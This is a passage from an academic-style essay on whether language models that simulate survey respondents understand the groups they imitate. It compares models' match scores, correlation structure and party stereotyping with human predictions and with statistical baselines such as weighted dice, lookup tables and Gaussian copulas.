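| Thirty written answers | 0.318 | 0.278 | 0.328 |
| Stated percentages | 0.291 | 0.229 | 0.244 |

An even spread across the answer options, which uses no information about the group, was 0.363 away from the survey answers. GPT-4 did much worse than that, and worst of the three models, when judged by its answer probabilities, but it did best when judged by the percentages it stated. Both early studies had used answer probabilities, so they probably underestimated how much information their models had.

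Meister and colleagues call the difference between the last two rows the knowledge-to-simulation gap. They measure it as the percentage by which a model's error grows when it writes out answers instead of stating percentages. The gap was 9% for GPT-3.5, 21% for GPT-4 and 44% for Anthropic's Opus, which had the lowest error of any model when stating percentages (0.226) but a rather high error when writing out answers (0.325).

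Some of the gap is sampling noise, since even thirty draws from the true distribution miss it by 0.115 on average. If this noise combines with a model's other errors as independent errors usually do, by the square root of the sum of squares, it would raise GPT-3.5's error from 0.291 to about 0.31, which is nearly its whole gap. It would raise Opus's error from 0.226 to about 0.25, which leaves part of its gap unexplained. This rough calculation suggests that the gap is real for some models and mostly noise for others.

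Even a real gap between a model's answers and a group's is weak evidence that the model misunderstands the group. In the coin experiment, models got the answer probabilities wrong even when they knew the coin's bias, so a model may also know a group's opinions and still have trouble matching its survey answers.

The stated percentages are the better evidence, but whether they show even modest understanding, or only knowledge of some figures, depends on where the figures come from. A model trained on Pew's report on gun laws can repeat the percentages without any understanding of why people chose those answers. The book survey is more informative because there was no published report to repeat. Meister and colleagues had 346 people say how likely they were to read various books, given a short summary of each. Republicans were more interested than Democrats in *Redeployment*, a former Marine's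 stories about the Iraq war, and Democrats were more interested in Barack Obama's memoir. To estimate such ratings, a model has to connect what a book is about with something about the group, which resembles the step from a reason to a new conclusion that Hills counts as part of understanding.

The results don't suggest that the models took this step very well. Persona prompts and examples helped less with the books than with Pew's questions. Models answering as Democrats also greatly overestimated Democrats' interest in reading in general. They answered "very likely" 25% of the time, compared with 12% for real Democrats, and "very unlikely" 13% of the time, compared with 33%. A crude association between Democrats and books could produce this pattern. Giving the models a few real percentages greatly reduced the error.

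On Sliwa's view, accurate percentages could count as a small part of understanding a group, but on Hills's view they wouldn't count until the model could connect them with reasons.

### Letters, order and evenly spread answers

A score can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the group. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US Census Bureau survey covering topics such as sex, income and health insurance. They measured answer probabilities in the usual way and found that all of the models, especially the smaller ones, favored the option labeled A. Reversing the order of the answers to the question about sex could make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, appear to represent a population with far too many women.

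To remove this bias, the team averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options. The averaged answers were spread almost evenly across the options, at least for models that had not been further trained to follow instructions. The spread of real answers varies much more from question to question. For instance, Americans divide almost equally into men and women, but nearly everyone answers no when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. On average, the models' answers were no closer to the census than to an even spread.

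A model that answers 50/50 to every question will seem to represent some groups better than others, although it has no information about any of them. Its total variation distance is 0.05 from a group split 55/45 on a question and 0.40 from a group split 90/10. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that in the American Community Survey, and in the opinion surveys earlier researchers had used, models seemed to best represent the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. The spread of a group's answers is a simpler explanation than the one earlier researchers had offered, that the training data contained more text by some groups than by others.

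In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) checked how far the order problem persists in later models. They generated 32 million answers to four political surveys from the United States and Germany, using ten models and eight ways of getting an answer. They showed the options with and without letters, in the original order and reversed, and measured how often a simulated person gave the same answer. On their scale, 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the largest models, agreement was only 0.27 when answers came from the usual answer probabilities, compared with 0.74 when the model had to pick an option in writing and 0.60 when it stated percentages. Stated percentages also gave some of the closest matches to subgroups on all four surveys, including one about the 2025 German election, whose results most of the models could not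 have seen in training.

Liu and colleagues also shuffled the answer options. The countries' match scores hardly changed, and for every model the scores before and after shuffling had a correlation of 0.97 or more. This shows that a model's list of best- and worst-matched countries is stable, but it doesn't show that the model's answers are stable, which would be a stronger result.

A milder form of the second problem may remain in current models. Liu and colleagues found that the average of all the countries' answers matched most individual countries better than DeepSeek-R1 did without a persona. DeepSeek-R1 also had very similar scores for the six countries it matched best, even though those countries differ from one another, and they concluded that it had captured something like an average view. Such a model will look well informed about any country whose answers are close to the average.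 We can conclude that a model has information about a particular country only if its answers move away from the average in the right direction when the prompt names that country.

### People on the same task

Meister and colleagues also had crowd workers estimate a group's answer distributions for Pew's questions and the books, with the same descriptions and examples as the models. The workers' estimates were an average distance of 0.250 from the actual distributions, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages and 0.219 for Opus's. The team didn't find the models' lead very encouraging, because people are known to be bad at guessing what their political opponents think, and no one would accept a poll made up of such guesses.

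An older study with moral questions shows most clearly how people go wrong. For *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (Graham, Nosek and Haidt, 2012), 2,212 American visitors to a research website filled in parts of a questionnaire that measures how much people care about preventing harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. Participants answered for themselves, as a typical liberal, or as a typical conservative, and most did more than one of these. The researchers compared the predictions with what liberals and conservatives had said about themselves, and with a nationally representative survey.

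The participants got the direction of every difference right. Liberals care more than conservatives about harm and fairness, and conservatives care more about loyalty, authority and purity. But participants exaggerated the size of these differences. On the six-point scale, the real gap between the two groups averaged 0.57 points, while the predicted gap averaged 1.41. Even people at the two ends of the political scale differed by only 0.98.

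Liberals exaggerated the most. Their largest mistake was underestimating how much conservatives care about harm and fairness. Conservatives were the most accurate about these two concerns, and moderates were the most accurate about the other three. Liberals also overestimated how much the typical liberal cares about harm and fairness, and conservatives underestimated how much other conservatives care about both.

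Graham and colleagues treated accuracy as a sign of how well people can see things from the other side's moral standpoint. Before the study, they had reasoned that liberals might find this harder, because someone who doesn't see loyalty, authority and purity as moral concerns may think a conservative who acts on them has no morals. They thought the results fit this idea, but cautioned that their volunteers weren't a representative sample and that conservatives who live among liberals may simply have met more people from the other side. So even in people, accurate prediction may come from exposure to a group as much as from insight into its values.

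These mistakes closely resemble the models' mistakes. Text-davinci-003's default answers were almost a caricature of liberal opinion, with over 99% approval of Biden, and the Anthropic model, when answering as Russians, was much stricter about sex than real Russians are. A stereotype based on a real difference can lead a person or a model to make errors like these. They correctly identify which group cares more about an issue but misjudge the size of the difference, which the match score depends on.

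### What a high or low score is evidence for

A score well above what an even spread across the answer options would get suggests that a model has accurate information about which views are common in a group. The evidence is stronger if the model does well for several groups that really differ. Hu and colleagues have some evidence that scores depend mainly on such information. Among eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam that covers many academic subjects, but only at 0.48 with scores on competition mathematics. These figures are only suggestive, because eight models is a small sample and stronger models tend to be better at most things.

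Extra reasoning didn't help much either. Letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason before it answered lowered its SimBench score slightly, from 40.80 to 39.46, while a higher reasoning setting raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 27.77 to 28.99. Ahnert and colleagues also found no consistent benefit. This might be because models don't work out a group's answers from its principles, but Hu and colleagues suggest instead that people often answer surveys by quick rules of thumb that careful reasoning doesn't reproduce. They also warn against mistaking higher scores for an understanding of human behavior. Models fine-tuned on survey data do improve on questions outside their training set, though, so they do more than look up past results.

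A low score is harder to interpret because it can have many causes. GPT-4 went from doing worse than an even spread across the answers to doing clearly better just because researchers asked it for percentages. A model may favor whichever answer is labeled A, or its training may discourage it from giving a Machiavellian's answers. If its stated percentages are still wrong after researchers have ruled out such causes, it probably lacks accurate information about how common the group's views are. It might still be able to give the group's reasons. The liberals in Graham and colleagues' study were worse than conservatives at predicting what liberals would answer, but they could presumably still explain better than conservatives why liberals care about fairness.

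## Whether related answers hang together as they do in the group

A value usually affects answers to more than one survey question. In the autonomy group from the assisted-dying example, supporters of assisted dying will tend to oppose seat-belt laws too, for the same reason. In the suffering group, knowing a member's answer on assisted dying wouldn't help a pollster guess their answer on seat belts. Correlations between answers therefore give some information about people's reasons, and a model that understands a group's values should roughly reproduce those correlations.

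People often can't infer these relations from the wording of the questions. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell (2025) surveyed 376 Americans and found that those who wanted the government to prioritize climate change also tended to think that more guns are bad for society. They also mention earlier research in which people's intention to get vaccinated was strongly related to whether they thought natural things were better than artificial ones.

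### Three correlations from the same percentages

The usual measure of how two answers go together is the correlation coefficient, $r$. It is +1 if the answers always rise and fall together, −1 if one always rises as the other falls, and 0 if neither tendency exists. For two yes/no questions, let $a$ and $b$ be the shares who say yes to each one, and $p$ the share who say yes to both. Then

$$r = \frac{p - ab}{\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}}.$$

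If half the group says yes to each question, this simplifies to $r = 4p - 1$. With those percentages, $p$ can be anything from 0 to 50%, so $r$ can be anything from −1 to +1.

| | $r = +1$ | $r = 0$ | $r = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Yes to the first only | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Yes to the second only | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| No to both | 50% | 25% | 0% |

Percentages further from 50% narrow the range of possible values for $r$ but rarely determine it. If 60% say yes to one question and 30% to the other, $r$ can still be anything from −0.80 to 0.53.

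### How consistent people are

The political scientist Philip Converse named this kind of consistency "constraint". A person's opinions show constraint to the extent that knowing one of them helps predict the others. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Converse (1964) argued that most Americans' opinions show little of it. According to the University of Michigan's Institute for Social Research, he argued that the voting public tends to have no clear understanding of ideology and doesn't hold consistent opinions across issues or over time. Constraint was concentrated among people who follow politics closely.

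Political scientists still argue about how to explain this. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) cites later work that attributes part of the apparent instability to measurement error. Someone with a settled opinion may still choose a different answer when asked again, because the question is vague or two options both seem about right. On either explanation, the answers pollsters collect are only loosely related to each other. A model that gave every simulated Democrat the party's platform would therefore describe real Democrats badly, because their answers are less consistent than that.

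### Consistency that logic requires

Some relations between answers hold in any group, so researchers can check them without doing a survey. Anyone who agrees that abortion should be legal ought to disagree that it should be illegal, and a question should get the same answer when it is reworded without changing its meaning. When Bang and colleagues reworded 14 political questions for simulated people, every type of persona they tried gave less stable answers than when it got the identical question twice.

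Averages have a logic too. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, had models rate how much harm various claims could do to particular groups, on a six-point scale. The models answered as men, as women, and as people in general. If the men's average for a claim is 2 and the women's is 4, the general average can't be 5. It has to satisfy

$$\mu_{\text{all}} = q\,\mu_{\text{men}} + (1-q)\,\mu_{\text{women}}$$

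for some share of men $q$ between 0 and 1. The weaker of their two tests allows $q$ to differ from claim to claim, and the stronger one requires a single $q$ for all the claims on a topic, since a population doesn't change its share of men between questions.

They ran both tests on 96 combinations of model, prompt and topic. The topics were abortion, Black Americans, illegal immigration and LGBTQ issues. Only 12 combinations passed the weaker test when it had to hold for at least 80% of the claims, and only 2 passed at 90%. In 19 of the 96, a single $q$ could account for all the answers. GPT-5-mini, the one reasoning model they tested, did not do much better than the rest.

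Some of these failures may be less serious than they sound. GPT-5-mini's simulated men and women differed by an average of only 0.10 points on the abortion claims, so a small shift caused by the wording of the general prompt could push that prompt's average outside the range between them. The test also assumes that men and women make up the whole population. But whatever the cause, a model that fails the test can't be describing one consistent set of people.

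A model can also become less consistent as it gets closer to the human answers. Neumann and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on people's ratings of 40 claims and tested it on 120 others. The model's gender differences agreed with those in a small human sample on 70% of topics before fine-tuning and on all topics afterwards, but its pass rate on the weaker logical test fell from 44% to 19%.

Passing such tests is no evidence that a model knows anything about the group. Someone could make up a number for men and a number for women, take the average, and pass every time.

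### Relations that only a survey can reveal

Researchers have to ask people to find out whether those who care about religion also want more respect for authority, because the answer doesn't follow from logic. They can then check whether a model's answers are related in the same way.

Williams and colleagues did this with the World Values Survey for ten groups: men, women, people over 30, old people, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans, people from the Middle East, liberals and conservatives. They compared Phi-3-mini, a small model, answering with personas, with OpinionGPT, which adds a separately fine-tuned component for each group to the same model.

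1. They left out 18 of the 193 questions because the answers have no natural order. For each of the other 175, they worked out every group's average answer on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. For every pair of questions, they calculated the correlation between the two sets of ten averages. It is positive if the groups that score high on one question also score high on the other. With 175 questions there are 15,225 pairs.
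3. They did the same with the model's answers.
4. They then calculated the correlation $\rho$ between the human list of correlations and the model's list. A high $\rho$ means that the same pairs of questions go together in both. They also calculated the root mean square error, which is a typical gap between a human correlation and the model's.

For comparison, they shuffled the human averages to remove any relation between questions, and they split the human respondents into two random halves. They also repeated the analysis after combining the questions into 12 broad topics.

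| | $\rho$, questions | Error, questions | $\rho$, topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | 0.638 | −0.018 |
| Personas | 0.158 | 0.679 | 0.240 |
| Shuffled human averages | −0.004 | 0.849 | 0.001 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.997 |

OpinionGPT matched the answer distributions better for eight of the ten groups, but it was worse than personas at reproducing which answers go together. Williams and colleagues suggest that its separately trained components may have diverged, whereas a single model answers for all the personas. Neither method comes close to the human ceiling. A researcher who looked only at the match scores would have picked OpinionGPT without knowing that it had lost the relations between topics altogether.

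This result may not apply to language models in general. Phi-3-mini was small even when it came out in 2024, and it is the only base model in the study. The correlations are also between group averages, not individuals, so shuffling the answers among a group's simulated members would not change the score. There are only ten averages, and the groups overlap, since every German is also a man or a woman. The study shows that a good match and a good correlation structure don't always occur together, but it doesn't show how often one occurs without the other in better models.

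Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, found a way to use something closer to individuals. He put 143 World Values Survey questions to a model in a single conversation, started again many times, and treated each conversation as one respondent. That gave him a correlation for every pair of questions, which he could set beside the correlation among real respondents in a country. He calls the overall difference the self-correlation distance. It adds up the squared gaps between the model's correlations $C^M_{ij}$ and the human ones $C^H_{ij}$ and takes the square root:

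$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\left(C^M_{ij} - C^H_{ij}\right)^2}.$$

The number is hard to interpret by itself, so he also calculated it between pairs of countries. The closest pair, China and Iran, were 0.64 apart, and the furthest, the United States and Iran, were 0.95 apart. The four models he tested were between 1.1 and 2.1 away from the human populations, so by this measure every model differed more from each population than Americans and Iranians differed from each other.

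Mistral, one of the models, came very close to Americans' average answers when it gave its reasons before each answer. The mean squared difference was 0.022, about the same as between two Western countries. But its self-correlation distance was 1.62, because its answers were far more strongly correlated with one another than people's are. LLaMA 3 was further from the American averages, at 0.059, but closer in structure, at 1.29. Across all models, languages and countries, the two measures had a correlation of −0.389, so a closer match on the averages tended to go with a worse match on the structure. The mean squared difference had only a moderate correlation, 0.465, even with another common measure that also takes questions one at a time but compares whole answer distributions.

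These too were small models, from 2023 and 2024, and Libovický gave them no personas. Conversations with a model differed only through randomness in its choice of words, and it isn't obvious that this variation should resemble the differences between people. When a model's earlier answers are in its context, its later answers may also be more consistent with them, which would strengthen the correlations. People remember their earlier answers too, but they already have opinions before the interview.

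### Asking about the relation directly

Asking a stronger model to predict one answer from another gives much better results. Ma and Powell turned 64 of Pew's questions into statements and had their 376 participants rate all of them, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They then told OpenAI's GPT-4o how a person had rated one statement and asked it to predict that person's rating of another. They did this for every ordered pair of statements and all five possible ratings, which took 20,160 prompts.

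For each pair of statements, Ma and Powell calculated the correlation between the ratings they had supplied and the ones GPT-4o predicted. These estimates had a correlation of 0.77 with the correlations among the participants. Similar wording within pairs might have been enough to produce this result, so they repeated the comparison using only pairs that a separate language-processing model rated as dissimilar. The figure dropped to 0.724, which is still high. GPT-4o evidently has a good deal of information about which opinions go together in the United States, including opinions on subjects with no obvious connection.

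GPT-4o also made the relations look too strong. The correlations among people ran from −0.65 to 0.76, with most of them in the middle, while GPT-4o's estimates clustered near −1 and +1. This is partly a result of the method. If a model predicts 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 as the supplied rating goes from 1 to 5, its predictions are cautious, rising by an average of only half a point for each point of the rating. Yet the correlation between the two lists is 0.94. Real people who give the same rating to one statement differ on the next, which brings human correlations closer to zero. GPT-4o gave nearly the same prediction each time it was supplied with a given rating, so its correlations stayed close to −1 or +1. The signs of its correlations are therefore better evidence than their sizes.

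A third study avoids this difficulty by predicting individuals' answers. Ma and Powell gave GPT-4o a participant's ratings of a few statements and asked it to predict the same participant's rating of another. Given ratings of eight dissimilar statements, it predicted the exact rating 41.9% of the time, compared with 29.4% for guessing. A statistical model trained on the participants' answers reached 45.5%. GPT-4o therefore achieved almost four fifths of the trained model's improvement over guessing, without any training on these participants.

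For 14 of the 64 statements, the eight dissimilar statements were better predictors than the eight most similar ones. If GPT-4o relied only on similar wording, it should have done worse with the dissimilar statements, but it did slightly better, with 42.2% against 40.8%.

The gap between this study and the two before it probably has more than one cause. GPT-4o is a much stronger model than Phi-3-mini or Mistral. Its task was also easier, since it only had to describe how one opinion bears on another, while the other models had to generate a whole population with correctly related answers. Meister and colleagues found the same kind of difference with percentages, which models estimate more accurately than they reproduce in simulated answers.

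### A public of partisans

Newer models still have this problem, so limited capability can't fully explain it. Bang and colleagues tested two open models from 2026, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, on three American surveys, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol on one of them. The models answered as personas, each with the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of an actual respondent. The team then compared how strongly answers on different issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were correlated among the personas and among the people. In the table, 1 means the correlations were equally strong in both groups.

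| | Qwen | Gemma | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.6–2.4 | 2.0–3.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of differences explained by party | 2.5–3.2 | 3.2–4.3 | 7.6 |
| Spread of answers within a party | 0.83–0.91 | 0.56–0.63 | 0.41 |

Two samples of real people differed from each other by no more than about 8% on the first measure. Nearly everyone in the simulated public is as consistent as the few people who follow politics closely in Converse's account of the real public. GPT-6.1-Sol is the most extreme on all three measures. However, it answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent, and the team had set it to reason only a little.

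This can happen even when the percentages are right. Suppose a country has two parties of equal size, and 70% of one party and 30% of the other say yes to each of two questions. Within each party, the two answers are unrelated. Overall, half the country says yes to each question and 29% say yes to both, so the correlation between the answers is $r = 4 \times 0.29 - 1 = 0.16$. If a model gives every persona the most common answer in its party, all the personas in one party say yes to both questions and all those in the other say no to both. Half the personas still say yes to each question, but $r$ rises to 1.

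Checking each party separately would catch that mistake, but it isn't enough to repair a simulation. Bang and colleagues adjusted the personas' answers until the percentages within each party matched those in a human sample. On one survey, Gemma's answers to unrelated questions were still about twice as strongly correlated as people's. This is perhaps the clearest evidence against relying on match scores, because the model is recent and its percentages had already been corrected within each party.

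Measurement error might seem to explain the excess, because people's slips and uncertain answers weaken the correlations between them. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of two questions, meaning the correlation between people's answers on one occasion and the next, then the correlation that a survey finds is roughly

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{stable}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}.$$

GPT-6.1-Sol's personas were about 1.38 times as reliable as people. Even after correcting for this, their unrelated opinions are more than three times as strongly correlated as they should be. Qwen's personas were less reliable than people, so the same correction increases their excess correlation.

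The same formula explains why the obvious remedies don't work. Researchers who want more varied personas often make the model choose answers more randomly, tell it that real people hold mixed views, or write each persona a life story. All of these lower the correlations between issues, but on Qwen they did so largely by making each persona's answers unreliable. When people answered one survey again ten days later, they changed sides on 8.1% of the questions, while these personas changed sides on 14.9% to 18.1% between two independent answers. After the team adjusted the answers to be about as reliable as people's, the personas matched the human correlations less well, because noise in their answers had produced the closer match.

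Real people differ from their party in lasting ways, so Bang and colleagues wrote such differences into the personas. One persona might be a strong Democrat who rarely follows politics, cares a lot about making her own choices, and is noticeably more conservative than other Democrats on taxes. With these additions, Qwen's answers to unrelated questions on the first survey were only 1.10 times as correlated as people's, and its personas were almost as reliable.

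Qwen could act on a departure from the party line that the prompt spelled out, but it didn't infer that someone who departs on three issues may well do so on a fourth. When the prompt described a persona's departures on three issues out of five, the correlations involving the other two were still 1.53 times the human level, practically the same as with no description at all. GPT-6.1-Sol made a different error by applying each departure to every question on that issue, which made answers within an issue about twice as strongly correlated as people's.

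### The logic of an ideology or a stereotype of its followers

A model might produce these too-consistent people because it applies an ideology's principles more strictly than the ideology's followers do. Someone who understands conservatism well would say that a conservative who favors low taxes on principle "should" also oppose a new spending program. But the model may also rely on a stereotype that being a Republican determines a person's opinion on everything.

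The details mostly point to a stereotype. In the two surveys where Bang and colleagues could compare them, the excess was larger between different issues than between questions on the same issue. A model that was merely too logical should do the opposite, since logic has more to say about two questions on climate policy than about climate policy and veterans' care. (Answers on the same issue are already strongly related among people, so there is less room to exaggerate, and this weakens the argument somewhat.)

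Models don't exaggerate every group difference. Neumann and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 overstated differences between men and women on topics such as entertainment, while newer models understated them on divisive topics. The gender gap in GPT-5-mini's answers on abortion claims was 1.89 points smaller than in their human sample. If the newer models stereotype, they seem to do it much more by party than by gender, perhaps because developers have trained them to avoid gender stereotypes.

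Some of the excess has nothing to do with party. GPT-6.1-Sol was also too rigid about individual departures from the party line. When Bang and colleagues showed Qwen's ordinary personas a short news-style text about, say, crime, their opinions on spending in that area moved more than six times as far as people's do, although the pattern of changes across issues correlated with the human one at 0.85. The model's responses largely reflected which consideration bears on which opinion, but they greatly overstated how much a single consideration counts with a real person, who has many others.

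I think both explanations are partly right, but neither describes a model that understands the group. Knowing what follows from a party's principles is an achievement, and GPT-4o's success with dissimilar statements suggests that models have at least some of the knowledge needed. But understanding the party's voters also requires knowing that most of them don't draw all those conclusions.

A more charitable possibility is that the models describe a real group, but the wrong one. People who follow politics closely probably write much of what appears online about it, and their opinions are more consistent than other people's. A model that learned from them might describe activists accurately but ordinary voters badly. Researchers could test this by comparing personas with only the most engaged respondents, but Bang and colleagues couldn't because none of their three surveys included a question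 about interest in politics.

Even among activists, consistent opinions needn't come from reasoning. Coppock and Green (2022) distinguish static constraint, where a person's opinions fit together at one moment, from dynamic constraint, where changing one opinion leads the person to change the others. Their sample of political elites showed static but not dynamic constraint. One of their experiments suggests this may be because other people are more likely to scold elites for taking inconsistent positions. If so, some politicians hold the standard set of opinions because their colleagues expect it, and correlations alone can't distinguish them from politicians who worked the set out from principles. Correlations also can't show whether a model has connected a group's opinions through the group's reasons or has only learned which opinions usually appear together.

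## Whether copying statistical associations is enough to pass

Researchers can find out how much a score depends on understanding by giving the same test to a statistical baseline, a procedure that plainly understands nothing. Recent studies include four kinds of baseline, and each does about as well as language models, or better, on at least one test.

### Weighted dice

The simplest baseline uses only a table of a group's answer percentages. Suppose 60% of a group favor assisted dying and 30% oppose seat-belt laws. To simulate a member, a computer picks an answer to each question independently at random, using the group's percentages as probabilities. A large set of simulated members will match the group on every question, apart from small chance differences, so this baseline gets a nearly perfect match score, like the survey table in the discussion of Block's argument.

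Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, found that the dice pass one test of correlation structure almost perfectly, even though they should fail any such test because each roll is independent of the others. They divided the American respondents to the World Values Survey into 730 overlapping groups, such as women in their thirties, and rolled dice weighted by each group's answer percentages. On the correlation measure that Williams and colleagues introduced, the dice scored 0.994, while two random halves of the real respondents scored 0.995 against each other. On the 2024 American National Election Studies survey, which covers voting and party loyalty, both figures were 0.999.

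The dice can pass because the Williams measure uses only group averages. Kumagae and Kaneko prove in Proposition 1 that shuffling answers within a group never changes the score. A group of four people illustrates this. The last column shows their answers about seat-belt laws after shuffling.

| | Favors assisted dying | Opposes seat-belt laws | Opposes seat-belt laws, after the shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
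| Ann | yes | yes | no |
| Ben | yes | yes | no |
| Carla | no | no | yes |
| David | no | no | yes |

Before the shuffle, the people who favor assisted dying are exactly the ones who oppose seat-belt laws, so the correlation between these two views is +1. The shuffle changes it to −1, but two of the four people still say yes to each question, so the group's averages don't change.

Let $A_{c,m}$ be the average answer of group $c$ to question $m$. The score depends on the simulated answers only through these averages. Shuffling the answers to one question within a group only reorders them, so every $A_{c,m}$ stays the same, and so does the score. Shuffling the real respondents' answers in this way, question by question, could destroy every connection between a person's answers, and the result would still score exactly 1 against the original data.

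The measure is meant to compare groups, so Kumagae and Kaneko don't consider this a defect. But a high score isn't evidence that simulated people combine their opinions as real people do.

The language models did much worse than the dice. Google's gemma-4-12B scored about 0.69 on the World Values Survey and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B about 0.55. The dice used the correct percentages for all 730 groups, which the models had to estimate.

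### A table of who answers what

A demographic lookup table predicts a particular person's answer. Building one requires individual records, because published percentages rarely break a group down finely enough. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) built theirs from half the respondents to two surveys and tested it on people from the other half. For the General Social Survey, the table returns the most common answer among people with the same degree, race, sex and political views. If fewer than 20 people match, it uses only degree and race, and if that still leaves too few, it returns the most common answer overall. For the World Values Survey, it starts with country, education and age group, and falls back on country.

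The team then gave four models the same information about each person, plus a few details such as region. The models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two of Meta's Llama models. On ten questions from the General Social Survey, the table predicted 58.9% of answers correctly. The best of the four models tied with it, and the worst got 49.6%. A logistic regression, a standard statistical model fitted to the same records, got 62.2%. On 16 questions from the World Values Survey, covering 63 countries, the table got 38.8% and the models scored about 11 to 22 points lower.

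The second gap looks worse than it is because most of those 16 questions have a ten-point scale, and a model that predicts 7 for someone who answered 8 gets no credit. Measured by distance, the best model was off by 1.83 points on average and the table by 1.74. The models still did worse, but the table's advantage may come largely from recording which numbers on the scale people tend to choose.

When Chen and colleagues asked the same four models for probabilities instead of a single answer, all four produced overall distributions on the General Social Survey that were very close to the human ones. Someone who saw only the match score could not have known that the models predicted individuals no better than the table did.

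It would also have hidden how strongly the models tied opinions to identity. Chen and colleagues measured this with the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between groups}}{\text{variation between groups} + \text{variation within groups}}.$$

If $\eta^2$ is 0, all groups have the same average answer, and if it is 1, everyone within a group gives the same answer. Americans' political views account for about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, compared with up to 67% among simulated Americans. On gender roles, the figures were about 10% for people and 60–69% for models. These are the largest gaps. Across questions, the median excess was between about 3 and 14 percentage points, excluding one model that mostly failed to produce usable probabilities.

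Copying would produce an excess of this kind. The lookup table is the extreme case of this fault, because it gives the same answer to everyone with the same recorded traits. Chen and colleagues suspect that models do something similar by giving the stereotypical answer for a profile.

Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, tested more directly whether models rely on demographic labels. They gave models eight of a person's earlier answers along with a demographic profile, which in one condition belonged to a randomly chosen other person. In that condition, the simulated answers differed between groups more often when grouped by the profile in the prompt than when grouped by people's actual demographics. A simulated panel can therefore reproduce a well-known difference between, say, Democrats and Republicans just because the prompts contain those words. Researchers often check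 simulated panels by looking for such differences, so a model can pass this check just by associating labels with answers.

However, Wang and colleagues disagree with Chen and colleagues about the direction of the error. In Wang's study, the models made groups too similar, especially in attitudes to government and inequality. The eight earlier answers may explain the disagreement, because they gave the models information besides the group label. The two teams also used different models and questions.

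### A copula

A Gaussian copula improves on the dice by making the rolls depend on one another. It needs completed questionnaires from real people, because a statistician has to know which answers came from the same person. Fitting and using it takes three steps:

1. Record the shares of people who chose each answer, as for the dice.
2. Rank people's answers to each question and work out how strongly the ranks on every pair of questions correlate.
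3. For each simulated person, draw one number $z_m$ per question from bell curves with those correlations, and turn each number into an answer.

The last step is $x_m = F_m^{-1}(\Phi(z_m))$, where $\Phi$ converts $z_m$ into a position between 0 and 1, and $F_m^{-1}$ finds the answer at that position in the group's distribution. If 60% of the group says yes to a question, a simulated person says yes whenever $z$ is below 0.25, because 60% of a standard bell curve lies below that point. For a question with 30% yes, the cutoff is −0.52. If the two $z$ values were independent, 18% of simulated people would say yes to both questions. If they correlate at 0.5, about 25% do, although each question still has the correct percentage of yes answers.

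A copula never uses the wording of the questions, so it would produce the same answers if the text were deleted and only the question numbers were left.

Two studies of workplace attitudes used a copula as their main point of comparison. One, *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, August 2026), reported on 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about their performance, engagement and attitudes to change at work. The researchers gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees and had each model fill in the questionnaire for each employee. They then combined five comparisons into a score between 0 and 1: the answer shares, the pattern of correlations, how closely answers to questions on the same topic agree, whether attitudes to change relate to performance through engagement, and the differences between demographic groups.

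The best model scored 0.81. A copula fitted to the other 163 employees scored 0.82, and the real answers of the 100 employees scored 0.89.

A tie on a combined score can hide large differences. A simple classifier could tell questionnaires completed by the models from real ones almost perfectly, and the simulated employees used a narrower part of the answer scale. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained a statistical model on simulated employees, its predictions of outcomes for real employees were worse than always guessing the average.

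The October follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), used the same employees and a corrected version of the score. It covered 47 text-generating models, including recent ones like Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The best model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.813, while the copula fitted to other employees scored 0.824. Newer models weren't closing the gap. The latest release scored clearly lower than an earlier one in 5 of 10 product lines, and clearly higher in none.

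The follow-up also found a weakness in the score. When the researchers compared everything with the 100 employees alone, a second sample of 100 real Lithuanian employees scored lower than the best models. With samples this small, the score can't rank the best models against real people, so the difference of a hundredth between the best model and the copula isn't meaningful either.

### Whether each real person has a counterpart

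Kumagae and Kaneko wanted a test that the dice couldn't pass, so they compared people's full sets of answers. The distance between two people is the average difference between their answers across all the questions. For ordered answers, the difference on a question is the number of steps between the two answers divided by the length of the scale. For unordered answers, it is 0 if they agree and 1 if they don't. In the example with Ann, Ben, Carla and David, Ann and Ben are at distance 0 before the shuffle. Afterwards, everyone in the shuffled group is at distance 0.5 from the original Ann, because each person differs from her on exactly one of the two questions.

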